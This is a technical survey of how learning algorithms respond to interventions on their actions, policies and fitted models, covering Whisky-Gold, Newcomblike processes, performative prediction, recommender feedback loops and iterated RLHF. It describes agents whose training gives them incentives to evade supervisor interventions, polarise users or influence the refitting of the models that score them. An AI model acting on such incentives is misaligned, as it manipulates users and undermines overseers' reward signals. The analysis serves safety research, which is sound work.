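Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ_t γ^t R_t | Π = π], where R_t is the reward at step t. It treats everything between the policy and the reward, including the modification, as a black box, so the solutions are exactly the policies that do best with the modification in place. Evolution strategies, which try variations on a policy and move towards those that get more reward, have this objective.

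The other objectives use a function Q(s, a), the value of executing action a in state s. For Bellman optimality, which is the basis of Q-learning, the condition is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max_a' Q(s', a')]

where s' is the next state and a' the next action. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q. P_A doesn't appear anywhere in this condition, so the solution is the policy that would be optimal if nothing modified the actions.

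Sarsa, another common algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action. With modified actions, there are two candidates for it:

- **Virtual policy value** draws a' from the policy π. Again P_A drops out, and the solution is the policy that is optimal without modification.
- **Empirical policy value** draws a' from P_A(· | π, s'), so it uses the action the agent really executes next. Its values are correct for the modified process. But the policy still picks the a with the highest Q(s, a), as though choosing an action guaranteed executing it. It therefore accounts for modifications at later steps and ignores the one at the current step.

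#### A verdict about training

Kenton and colleagues redrew the diagram from this study of overridden actions. In the original diagram the decision node is the policy, so a response incentive on P_A describes the training process at the policy level. It applies even to algorithms that only receive samples of behaviour, because they may still return a different policy under a different P_A.

Unusually, Langlois and Everitt draw each diagram to show the causal structure that an algorithm optimises over, which may differ from the true structure of the environment. For reward maximisation, P_A has arrows to the policy and to the executed actions. For Bellman optimality and virtual policy value, they delete the arrows to the actions, and the response incentive disappears. Empirical policy value doesn't correspond to a well-defined optimisation problem, so it has no complete diagram with a single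 decision. They draw only its first step, with the later policy held fixed.

The diagrams also separate two ways a policy can adapt. It can steer towards states where the modification does less harm, or it can change its own probabilities so that the modification works out better at the current step. Reward maximisation allows both, empirical policy value allows only the steering, and the remaining two objectives allow neither.

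Only two of the four algorithms respond to P_A. An analyst who drew only the true environment would predict that all four do.

#### Do the algorithms reach these solutions?

Langlois and Everitt prove convergence for algorithms that keep a table with one value for each pair of state and action. Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the values of the unmodified process if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa does the same if its policy also becomes greedy, meaning that it ends up always picking the action with the highest value. Both results require learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly.

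The exploration condition is harder to meet than usual. Q-learning normally explores by occasionally picking a random action, but a modification can prevent the agent from ever executing some actions.

Empirical Sarsa converges under similar conditions if its objective has a solution, but a solution may not exist. In a counterexample with one choice, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, with γ = 0.9. The modification replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy is not certain to pick action 3, that action is worth more than 2, so the greedy policy always picks it. But then the modification replaces the next choice with action 2, so action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, which is less than action 1. The objective therefore has no solution, because no policy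 is greedy with respect to its own values.

#### The whisky experiment

A simplified case shows how the four objectives lead to different behaviour. Suppose a route with a glass of whisky on it gives a reward of 1 and a dry route gives none. On both routes, a correct last step then earns 10. An agent that has drunk the whisky loses control 90% of the time and then takes the correct step only half the time, so its probability of taking the correct step is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The whisky route is really worth 1 + 0.55 × 10 = 6.5, against 10 for the dry one. An algorithm that values the last step as though the agent would execute its choice values the whisky route at 11.

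The real experiment used a small version of Whisky-Gold, a grid world from a set of safety tests that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. The agent must reach a goal on a grid four squares wide and two high. If it passes over the whisky, it gets a small reward, and from then on a random move replaces its chosen move with probability 0.9. Langlois and Everitt biased those random moves away from the goal because, on such a small grid, unbiased ones would reduce the agent's total reward only slightly.

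The main results come from 15 runs of each algorithm, after 10^8 training steps. An appendix gives results for 10 runs of 10^7 steps. The measure was whether the trained policy was more likely to move towards the whisky or away from it at the first opportunity.

| Objective | Algorithm | Whisky route in the simplified case (dry route: 10) | Drinks in the experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | 11 | yes |
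| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | 11 | yes |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | 6.5 | no |
| Reward maximisation | evolution strategies | 6.5 | no |

Leike and colleagues had seen the same difference between Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa. They attributed it to Sarsa being on-policy: it evaluates the policy it is following, while Q-learning evaluates the best policy it knows of. Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy but drinks, so that explanation fails. The results depend on where the next action in the update comes from.

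Which intervention a learning algorithm responds to also depends on what the designers record. The Q-learning agent in this experiment receives the move it executed. If the designers recorded the move it had chosen instead, Q-learning would treat the stumbling as part of how the grid works and learn to avoid the whisky. This only works when the modification depends on the chosen action alone, because a modification that depends on the rest of the policy can't be treated as part of the environment.

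Langlois and Everitt also tested settings in which a supervisor can intervene, and the algorithms again differed in whether their policies took the intervention into account.

#### A bandit that inverts the policy

An appendix includes the paper's only test of a policy gradient. The agent chooses among three arms that pay 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favours whichever arms the policy makes unlikely:

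P_A(a | π) ∝ exp(−3π(a))

| Algorithm | Policy's probabilities for the arms paying 1, 0 and −1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 |
| Evolution strategies | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.55 |

A policy that picked arms uniformly at random would get 0, so four of the five algorithms learned to do worse than chance. Empirical Sarsa, which avoided the whisky, fails here because there is no later step, so only the current modification matters. REINFORCE didn't find the policy that maximises reward either. Langlois and Everitt say that it behaves differently from every other algorithm they analyse, and leave a precise description to future work. One three-armed bandit is weak evidence about policy gradients in general, but it shows that an algorithm can adjust the policy directly without optimising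 at the policy level.

### Learners that assign values to actions

In a modified-action process, the policy affects which action the agent executes, but not the consequences of that action. In the depot, the controller executes whatever action it chooses, but the payoff of that action depends on the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this second case. It defines a Newcomblike decision process as a Markov decision process in which transitions and rewards can depend directly on the policy as well as on the state and the action.

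One of their examples is an autonomous car. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin each morning to decide whether the car drives carefully or aggressively, and nobody else on the road knows the result. Careful driving would probably do better, because the harm it prevents would outweigh the extra travel time. But if a manufacturer sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit is lost. The experiment measures an action-level effect, while the manufacturer's choice has a policy-level effect.

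The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds a small sum. Someone who can predict the agent's policy has already put a large sum in the opaque box if they predicted that the agent would take only that box. In Bell and colleagues' version, if x is the policy's probability of taking one box, then one-boxing earns 10x on average and two-boxing earns 10x + 5. Two-boxing earns 5 more under every policy, but the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to always take one box. The problem has the same structure as the depot example, with two-boxing in the place of evening charging. The direct term for x is −5, and the term for the prediction is +10.

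#### Where they can settle

Bell and colleagues consider value-based agents, which estimate the value of each action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. The true expected return from taking action a in state s and otherwise following policy π is q_π(a | s). A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest q_π in its state. The term comes from a school of decision theory in which a rational decision must still look best to someone who has already made it.

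They prove that if such an agent becomes greedy in the limit, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges, then it can only converge to a strongly ratifiable policy. This is because if the policy settled on an action that was worse than another, given that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the agent would switch. Q-learning and Sarsa meet the accuracy condition when they store their estimates in a table, explore forever with suitable learning rates, and face an environment that depends continuously on the policy.

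For a single decision, strong ratifiability is the same test as stability in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. The only policy that passes is two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and "always evening" in the depot. A value-based controller that converges while it keeps exploring will therefore behave as the action-level analysis predicts and earn 1 a day.

The theorem requires endless exploration. Without it, the agent may never learn what an untried action would earn, and only a weaker condition holds, under which all the actions the policy takes must be equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. A depot controller that happened to start with night charging and never tried evening charging could go on earning 3 for years, more because it lacked data on evening charging than because it had learned anything about the forecaster.

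Some optimal policies fail even the weaker condition. Bell and colleagues give a problem in which both actions receive a penalty of 100(x − 1/2)², where x is the policy's probability of taking the first action, and the first action also receives a reward of 1. The optimal policy takes the first action with probability 101/200. No value-based learner can converge to this policy, because it mixes two actions of unequal value.

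#### When they never settle

Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous Newcomblike process has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the decision problem Death in Damascus, a man chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicts the man will choose. The only ratifiable policy is to decide by tossing a fair coin. An ε-greedy agent takes the action it rates highest except when it occasionally acts at random, so it can't follow this policy and can't converge.

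Softmax agents can randomise freely, since they choose each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. A "temperature" parameter, which falls during training, controls how strongly they favour the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested these agents on a variant of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Over tens of thousands of short runs, the agents reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

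Slow cooling doesn't always help. The paper includes a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to mix the actions evenly. A softmax agent that comes near this policy tends to move away, and the paper proves that a broad class of learners, including softmax agents that keep exploring, almost surely never converges to it. The paper conjectures, without proof, that the same holds in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, when a loss is ten times as large as a win. In five plotted runs of this game, the agent's policy kept moving.

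A learner can take the same action almost all the time even if its policy never converges. This can happen when an ε-greedy depot controller averages its past earnings from each action, and the supplier reads each new policy at once and updates its forecast to match. If the controller starts with night charging, it earns about 3 a day, while its occasional trial evenings earn about 4. After enough trials, the evening average passes 3 and the controller switches. The supplier then forecasts evening charging, which now earns about 1, so the evening average drops back below 3 almost immediately and the controller returns to nights. This cycle repeats, but the controller still charges at night on nearly every day. A controller that starts with evening charging earns about 1 from it and about 0 from trial nights, so it keeps charging in the evening.

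This doesn't contradict the theorem, which restricts where a policy can converge. Bell and colleagues have separate results for how often an agent takes each action when its policy keeps changing. If those frequencies converge, every action with a positive share must earn the same reward when the agent always plays it. That rules out a lasting split between evening charging, which earns 1, and night charging, which earns 3, but it allows night charging to have a share of 100%. To predict behaviour, an analyst therefore has to know the starting point and the exploration scheme as well as the ratifiable policies.

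#### Assigning values to policies

Other learners avoid the problem by estimating the value of each policy instead of each action. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier studies usually show that such learners converge to the policy with the highest expected return among those considered. Bell and colleagues also mention recent attempts to train a network that predicts return from a description of the policy, although it was unclear how practical this would be.

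The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also scores whole policies. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold 10 and 1, and a predictor of accuracy α reads the agent's policy. The expected return changes with the probability of one-boxing at a rate of 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent took one box above this accuracy and two boxes below it, as the optimal policy does. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested planning. An agent that had to learn α from experience would first need to try different policies and see how the predictor reacted.

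The 2021 results are early and concern small systems. The convergence proofs by Langlois and Everitt cover tables of values, and their environments have a handful of states. Most of the analysis by Bell and colleagues also concerns tables, often with a single state. Their main theorem extends to neural networks whose value estimates become accurate, but large networks may not reach that accuracy. They leave policy gradients to later work, which matters because developers commonly train language models with policy gradient algorithms.

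### Language-model agents

A language model adds a complication, because its behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the depot hands its charging decisions to a language model, which then reads in a message that the supplier has begun refitting its forecaster every week. The model may work out that regularly charging at night would now be worthwhile, and keep doing it. Kenton and colleagues allowed for such cases by saying only that a frozen policy generally isn't an agent.

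"Policy" can then mean two things:

- If the policy is the weights, it is a fixed rule from everything the model might read to everything it might do. The message is an observation, and the switch to night charging is the old rule applied to a new input.
- If the policy is the plan, the model chooses it after reading the message, and the switch is a change of policy.

The same announcement is a post-policy intervention for the weights, which are already in place, and a pre-policy intervention for the plan, so an analyst who writes do(Π = π') has to say whether π' replaces the weights or the plan. The difference also affects what we can infer from training. Policy gradient training against a fixed forecaster rewards evening charging and so follows the direct term, but a model with general reasoning skills might still calculate the total if told about the refitting. Its plan may therefore follow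 a different slope from the one that shaped its weights.

#### Do they pursue the goal they are given?

Incentive analysis assumes that the agent is close to optimal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something near this assumption, namely how far a model uses the capabilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

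GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π0]) / (max_{π_c} E[R_{π_c}] − E[R_π0])

R_π is the model's return on a task, π0 acts at random, and the maximum is over policies with the same capabilities as the model. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its capabilities allow, so a weak model can score 1 on a task it performs badly. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance.

The tasks involved stacking blocks into towers from noisy measurements of their heights. To estimate a model's capability, the researchers tested it on each step alone, such as measuring one block, and simulated how well it would do on the larger task if it performed every step as well as it had in isolation. Most of the models did worse than this estimate. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that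 it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. An instruction to "really go for it" improved performance, but it stayed well below what the model's capabilities allowed.

The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are no guide to current systems. The finding more likely to last is that an incentive can be present in the diagram but affect behaviour only weakly. If a model won't take a second measurement to build a better tower, it may not work out how a forecaster would respond to its habits either. The block world can't test this, because nothing in it adapts to the model's policy. It does include modified actions, since on some tasks a random action replaces the model's choice 20% of the time. But the researchers used this to make the task harder and didn't examine whether plans allowed for it.

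#### Do they adapt to a changed layout?

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to testing adaptation. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, to walk to a goal in grid worlds one step at a time, with the whole map always visible as text. Fewer of its moves were optimal on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

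They then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes require different moves but leave the difficulty the same. None of them made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. The model found routes through the new maps with its weights fixed, which is the kind of adaptation in context that the second reading of "policy" describes.

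The results with keys and doors were less clear-cut. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In a third layout, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without the key.

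An optimal agent has no reason to react to a useless key, so there is no response incentive on it. The model reacts anyway, perhaps because keys usually matter in the texts and games it learned from. An agent that isn't optimal may therefore respond to something even when there is no response incentive on it.

#### Announced interventions

The model in each experiment is not told that its surroundings will respond differently to its policy. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that are told which intervention is in force before they choose a policy. The interventions change how variables in the environment behave or hide some of them from the agent. If the agent's policy is nearly optimal under every intervention, an observer who knows its utility function can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices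 alone. The reconstruction is exact if the policies are exactly optimal.

The method relies on switching points. For example, an agent might choose between two treatments when a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of the condition until the agent changes its choice. At that point the agent must value the two treatments equally, which gives an equation for the effects it implicitly expects.

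The theorem doesn't cover the depot because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environmental variables that feed into its utility, whereas the charging policy changes the forecast. It also assumes near-optimal responses and doesn't show that any language model gives them. Levine notes that the theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the causal model internally.

The switching method could still reveal which intervention a language model's plan responds to. An experimenter would describe the depot's payoffs to the model, state how closely the forecast follows its charging policy (α), and repeat the test with different values of α. A model that compares whole policies should switch from evening to night charging as α passes 1/3, while one that compares single days should choose evening charging at every value. The experimenter would also need to vary the story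 and the payoffs, because a model that recognised Newcomb's problem might just repeat an answer from its training text.

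## When other models are retrained on the agent's behaviour

The depot cannot influence how its supplier retrains the forecaster, but a company that runs a recommender usually trains both the recommender and the models that score it. The company can therefore adopt the 2021 redesign, which rewards predicted clicks instead of real ones. Everitt and colleagues note that the recommender still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it keeps picking posts the user likes.

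The redesign works only if the click model leaves out any change of opinion that earlier posts caused. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get on its own, but this removes only the influence of surrounding posts. If someone has read polarising posts on the platform for a year, their reaction to a single post today reflects the opinions they now hold. To leave out those earlier effects, designers need data from people the recommender hasn't influenced yet.

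Ordinary logs are much easier to obtain, but they don't meet the condition. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan et al., 2026) describes such logs as a product of the system that engineers are trying to improve, because the deployed policy, users' past behaviour and the platform's filters all shape them.

### A click model fitted to ordinary logs

In a constructed example, a recommender shows either calm or polarising posts, and s is the share of polarising posts under its policy. Its reward is the click rate that a click model predicts. After refitting, the model predicts 0.5 for calm posts and 0.4 + 0.3s for polarising ones, because people who see more polarising posts become more likely to click them. If the click model met the condition, it would predict 0.4 for polarising posts under every policy, and calm posts would be better whether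 we compared actions or policies.

At the action level the click model stays fixed, so polarising posts are better only if 0.4 + 0.3s is above 0.5, which means s above 1/3. Suppose the company alternates between optimising the recommender against the current click model and refitting the click model to the new logs. If s starts below 1/3, the recommender switches to calm posts and stays at s = 0. If s starts above 1/3, it switches to polarising posts and stays at s = 1. At exactly 1/3 the two kinds of post are equally good, and a small change in s in either direction decides the outcome. A team that first chose between the two kinds by coin toss, to gather data, would start at s = 1/2. Its first click model would predict 0.55 for polarising posts, so the recommender would switch to them and never go back to calm ones.

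At the policy level, the value of a share s is

J(s) = 0.5(1 − s) + (0.4 + 0.3s)s = 0.5 − 0.1s + 0.3s²

This is highest at s = 1, where the recommender earns 0.7. The grid shows why the verdicts can differ:

| Rule in use | Click model fitted to "always calm" | Click model fitted to "always polarising" |
|---|---|---|
| Always calm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always polarising | 0.4 | 0.7 |

"Always calm" is the better rule in the first column and "always polarising" is better in the second, so the action-level comparison depends on the recommender's history. Along the diagonal, "always polarising" is better by 0.2.

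There is no control incentive on the click model if the decision node is a single post, because today's post can't change a model the company has already fitted. The incentive is present when the decision node is the policy. "Always polarising" earns 0.7 with the click model fitted to it, but would earn only 0.4 with the one "always calm" would have produced. The designers removed the direct reward for changing opinions, but refitting the click model lets the agent gain from changing them again.

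For learners that move in small steps, the starting value of s matters. The action-level slope, which holds the click model fixed, is positive only when s is above 1/3, but the policy-level slope, that of J, is −0.1 + 0.6s, which is positive when s is above 1/6. Between 1/6 and 1/3, a learner that follows the action-level slope therefore moves towards calm posts, while one that follows the policy-level slope moves towards polarising ones. Below 1/6, both move towards calm posts, and only a search that tries very different policies would find the one that scores 0.7.

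### When repeated retraining settles

Research on performative prediction studies this cycle of optimising and refitting. In the notation introduced earlier, a performatively optimal model minimises DPR(θ, θ), which is called the performative risk. Repeated retraining instead fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ DPR(θ_t, θ)

The models that this step leaves unchanged are the performatively stable ones.

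According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), retraining is sure to converge to a single stable model when ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, β is how much a change in the data shifts the slope of the loss, and γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The distance to the stable model shrinks by at least a constant factor each round of retraining, and ordinary gradient descent reaches the same model. The earlier analysis doesn't cover strong effects, where ρ is far above 1.

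A second constructed example shows the difference between the two kinds of solution. A platform uses a click model to rank posts, placing those with higher predicted click rates nearer the top of the page, where people click more. If the model predicts a click rate of m for a post, the actual rate is 0.2 + 0.5m. The engineers score the model by squared error, so each retraining sets the prediction to the last click rate they observed. Starting from 0.8, the predictions are 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and so on towards 0.4, where the prediction is correct. Here ρ is 0.5, and each round halves the distance to 0.4.

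The stable prediction of 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.24. But the expected squared error of any deployed prediction m is 0.2 + 0.1m, so the optimal prediction is 0, with an error of 0.20. This model predicts that nobody will click, although a fifth of people do. Its error is lower because the platform buries the post, which makes people's behaviour more predictable. The redesign was meant to prevent this kind of manipulation, but here the manipulation reduces the click model's own error.

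Retraining thus compares models by rule replacement, while minimising the performative risk requires a policy-level intervention. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes this intervention explicit by writing the risk with do(Θ = θ), where Θ is the parameter of the deployed model. It also compares deploying a model with deploying none, which the original framework does not do. For a recommender, that comparison would show how much the whole system had changed what people click.

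The recommender with calm and polarising posts doesn't meet the convergence condition. Its reward is linear in s for any fixed click model, so γ is zero, and its best response jumps from one extreme to the other. Mandal notes that a regularised version of repeated optimisation can still converge if the environment changes gradually enough with the policy. If the designers subtract 0.3(s − 1/2)² from the reward to keep the feed varied, the best share against a click model fitted to share m is 1/3 + m/2. Starting from an all-calm feed, the shares are 0.33, 0.5, 0.58 and so on towards 2/3, and every other starting point leads there too. With the original click model frozen, the share would have stayed at 1/3, so refitting doubles it. The convergence condition guarantees that the process settles, but the designers may not like the result.

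The word *optimal* can also mislead, because it refers to the operator's loss or reward. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* describes existing methods as finding stable but suboptimal policies, and aims for the optimal one. Miller and colleagues likewise developed algorithms that minimise the performative risk directly. In the click example, an algorithm that minimised this risk would show only polarising posts, whereas repeated retraining from a calm start would leave users' opinions unchanged.

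### Incentives that an outer training loop reveals

A company could end up with such an algorithm without intending to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how this might happen. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

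Their test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. The reward depends on the agent's current action and its previous one, which it can't see:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward on the current step. But an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. This is the same structure as in the depot example, with the previous action in place of the forecast. Krueger and colleagues set up the learners to count only the current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect, and cooperation was a sign that training had revealed the incentive to influence the future.

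Learners trained with REINFORCE alone defected. The researchers then added population-based training as an outer loop. It runs many learners in parallel and, every T steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the learning rates. With large populations and small T, the learners often cooperated, although the reward was unchanged. REINFORCE compares actions, but the outer loop compares learners whose rewards include the effects of their own earlier choices.

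Looking further ahead only partly explains the cooperation. When the researchers used REINFORCE as the outer loop and summed the rewards over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. Their explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is collecting the benefit. A learner that switches to defection earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 on every later step, so it soon ranks below the steady cooperators.

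The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent that ignored future rewards cooperated most of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so its estimates came mostly from two cells of the table, "defected, then defected" and "cooperated, then cooperated", and those made the two actions look about equally good. The behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The researchers had started the agent with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and had set its previous action to "cooperate". Without this start, it always learned to defect.

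In a second test, which used supervised learning, a model predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance on the next step. This distorted prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent predicted 0, while adding population-based training often led them to distort their predictions. A click model tuned with population-based training could therefore acquire an incentive of its own.

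Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article raised a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks, and they compared 20 learners with and without population-based training over 20 trials. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience.

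More accurate recommenders might change their users more anyway, so the researchers also compared drift at equal accuracy. The outer loop still caused more drift above 60% accuracy, but caused less below that level. This supports their explanation, but the simulation is crude. It was designed so that drift occurs, and the results held only when the initial audience was evenly mixed and its composition changed faster than people's interests.

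#### Context swapping and its limits

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If depots exchanged controllers every day, a controller that charged at night would leave the cheap tariff to its successor and gain no advantage over the other controllers. This works only if there are more copies than steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop ranks the learners, and if the copies do not affect one another.

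In the two tests, context swapping stopped all the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating. It also brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level without an outer loop, except in a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it made no clear difference to the drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that setting, because the copies diverge and the best recommendations come to differ between them. A more basic obstacle is that real platforms rarely have several separate populations of users to rotate through.

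### A/B tests with a shared training pool

Companies often choose between recommenders with an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different algorithms. If engineers retrain both algorithms on data from all users, each is tested with models fitted to the mixed data. The test then compares two entries in the same column of the grid, not two whole policies as it appears to.

In the click example, suppose 10% of users get only polarising posts, the rest get only calm ones, and the company refits one click model to all the logs. Then s is 0.1, and the predicted click rates are 0.43 for polarising posts and 0.5 for calm ones, so calm posts score 0.07 higher on the test. Yet moving everyone from calm to polarising posts would raise the click rate by 0.2. The test gives the wrong sign whenever fewer than a third of users see polarising posts.

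*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that sharing data can reverse which of two learning algorithms looks better. It compares them by regret, the reward an algorithm loses by not always picking the best option. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far, can get stuck on a bad one, so its expected regret when run alone grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its regret stays below a constant, because the other algorithm does the exploring. The greedy algorithm then looks better in a test where the two share data, although it would do far worse if a company deployed it to everyone. The true gap in regret grows like T, but the measured gap has the opposite sign and grows like log T. The test still gives the correct sign when the worse algorithm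 is worse because it explores too much.

They also propose a check: gradually shift traffic to the apparent winner and watch the overall average. If the average falls, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm. In the click example, this works only part of the time. With polarising posts at 25% of traffic, calm posts appear better, but moving traffic to them at first lowers the average slightly, from 0.494 to 0.492. If polarising posts start at 10%, the average rises steadily from 0.493 to 0.5, so the check gives no warning. This is more a limit on where the check applies than a flaw, since it was not designed for users whose tastes change.

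Another option is to retrain each algorithm only on data from its own group. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this a data-diverted experiment. It is meant to keep the feedback loop within each algorithm and cut the loop between them. They aim to compare algorithms that have each trained on data from a world where everyone uses that algorithm, which is the diagonal of the grid. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) has the same target. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that the ordinary test sometimes exaggerated, by almost a factor of ten, how often users took up an algorithm's suggestions. Separating the data reduced this bias but introduced another, because each algorithm had less data to learn from and this hurt some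 algorithms more than others.

Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the problem in a large commercial recommender, whose engineers promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. People in other countries whose tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries also watched more recent content than before, presumably because the shared models had learned which new items were popular. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison doesn't fully establish the cause.

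Running two tests, one with shared data and one with separate data, comes closest to separating the action-level and policy-level interventions in a working system. The separation is still imperfect. In the shared test, the other models train on data from both policies instead of the old policy alone, and the separate test changes the amount of data as well as its source.

Randomising single recommendations doesn't measure how a policy changes the ranking model and users' habits over time. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes an agent for Pinterest's home feed that chooses how to weight a ranking model's predictions for each request. On at most 1.25% of requests, engineers pick the weights uniformly at random and record how people respond. This gives clean action-level estimates, but the ranking model and users' habits are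 still products of the remaining requests. The engineers retrain the agent after an update to the ranking model only if the update changes which predictions the agent weights or shifts those predictions substantially, so a slow drift in users' tastes might never trigger retraining.

### Reward models retrained on a policy's outputs

Developers of language models face a similar loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. As the language model changes, it produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and some of them can score well even though people wouldn't like them. Many developers therefore collect new preferences on the latest answers, retrain the reward model, and repeat.

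*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of retraining with small open models, using a much larger, fixed reward model in place of human judges. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the fixed model's scores tended to shrink over the rounds, and combining the preferences from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Most methods gained little after the third round, and none had fully closed the gap after the fourth.

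These results don't carry over to the click model. The judge's preferences were the same in every round, so retraining moved the reward model towards a fixed target. In the click example, the policy changes what people like, so a refitted click model can be perfectly accurate about users whom the recommender has polarised. If language models influenced the people who rate them, new preference data would have the same defect, and an experiment with a fixed judge couldn't detect it.

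*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) compares a frozen reward predictor with one recalibrated during training. The researchers checked both against real outcomes for four proposals in each of 60 test situations. Both gave similarly reliable feedback early on, but the frozen predictor became less reliable as the model making the proposals changed. This shows a drawback of freezing a fitted model, but the experiment tested the accuracy of the feedback, not whether an agent gains by influencing the next recalibration.

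Wolf and colleagues' procedure also compares policies only by rule replacement. Within each round, the language model trains against a frozen reward model, and the developers never score rival policies by the reward model each would produce. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes the same feedback in language models that help generate their own training data, and develops a way to estimate how sensitive the data are to the deployed model, which would give the refitting effect directly. None of these studies trains one agent against a frozen model and an identical agent against a model refitted to each candidate policy. The evidence therefore shows that the loops exist and can reverse a comparison, but not how often training produces policies that exploit them.

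## Choosing which verdict to rely on

When the action-level and policy-level verdicts differ, an analyst has to decide which one to use. If the aim is to predict or change what a trained agent does, the choice depends on the specific purpose and on facts about the system. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about which comparison a rational agent ought to make, but that is a separate question, and an analyst can usually settle the factual one without answering it.

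### Matching the intervention to the purpose

| Purpose | What to vary | Fitted variables |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a frozen model for reliance on an attribute | the attribute, by do(X = x), with the model's policy fixed | frozen |
| Forecast what training will produce | actions or policies, whichever the training process compares | in the state they are in when training compares them |
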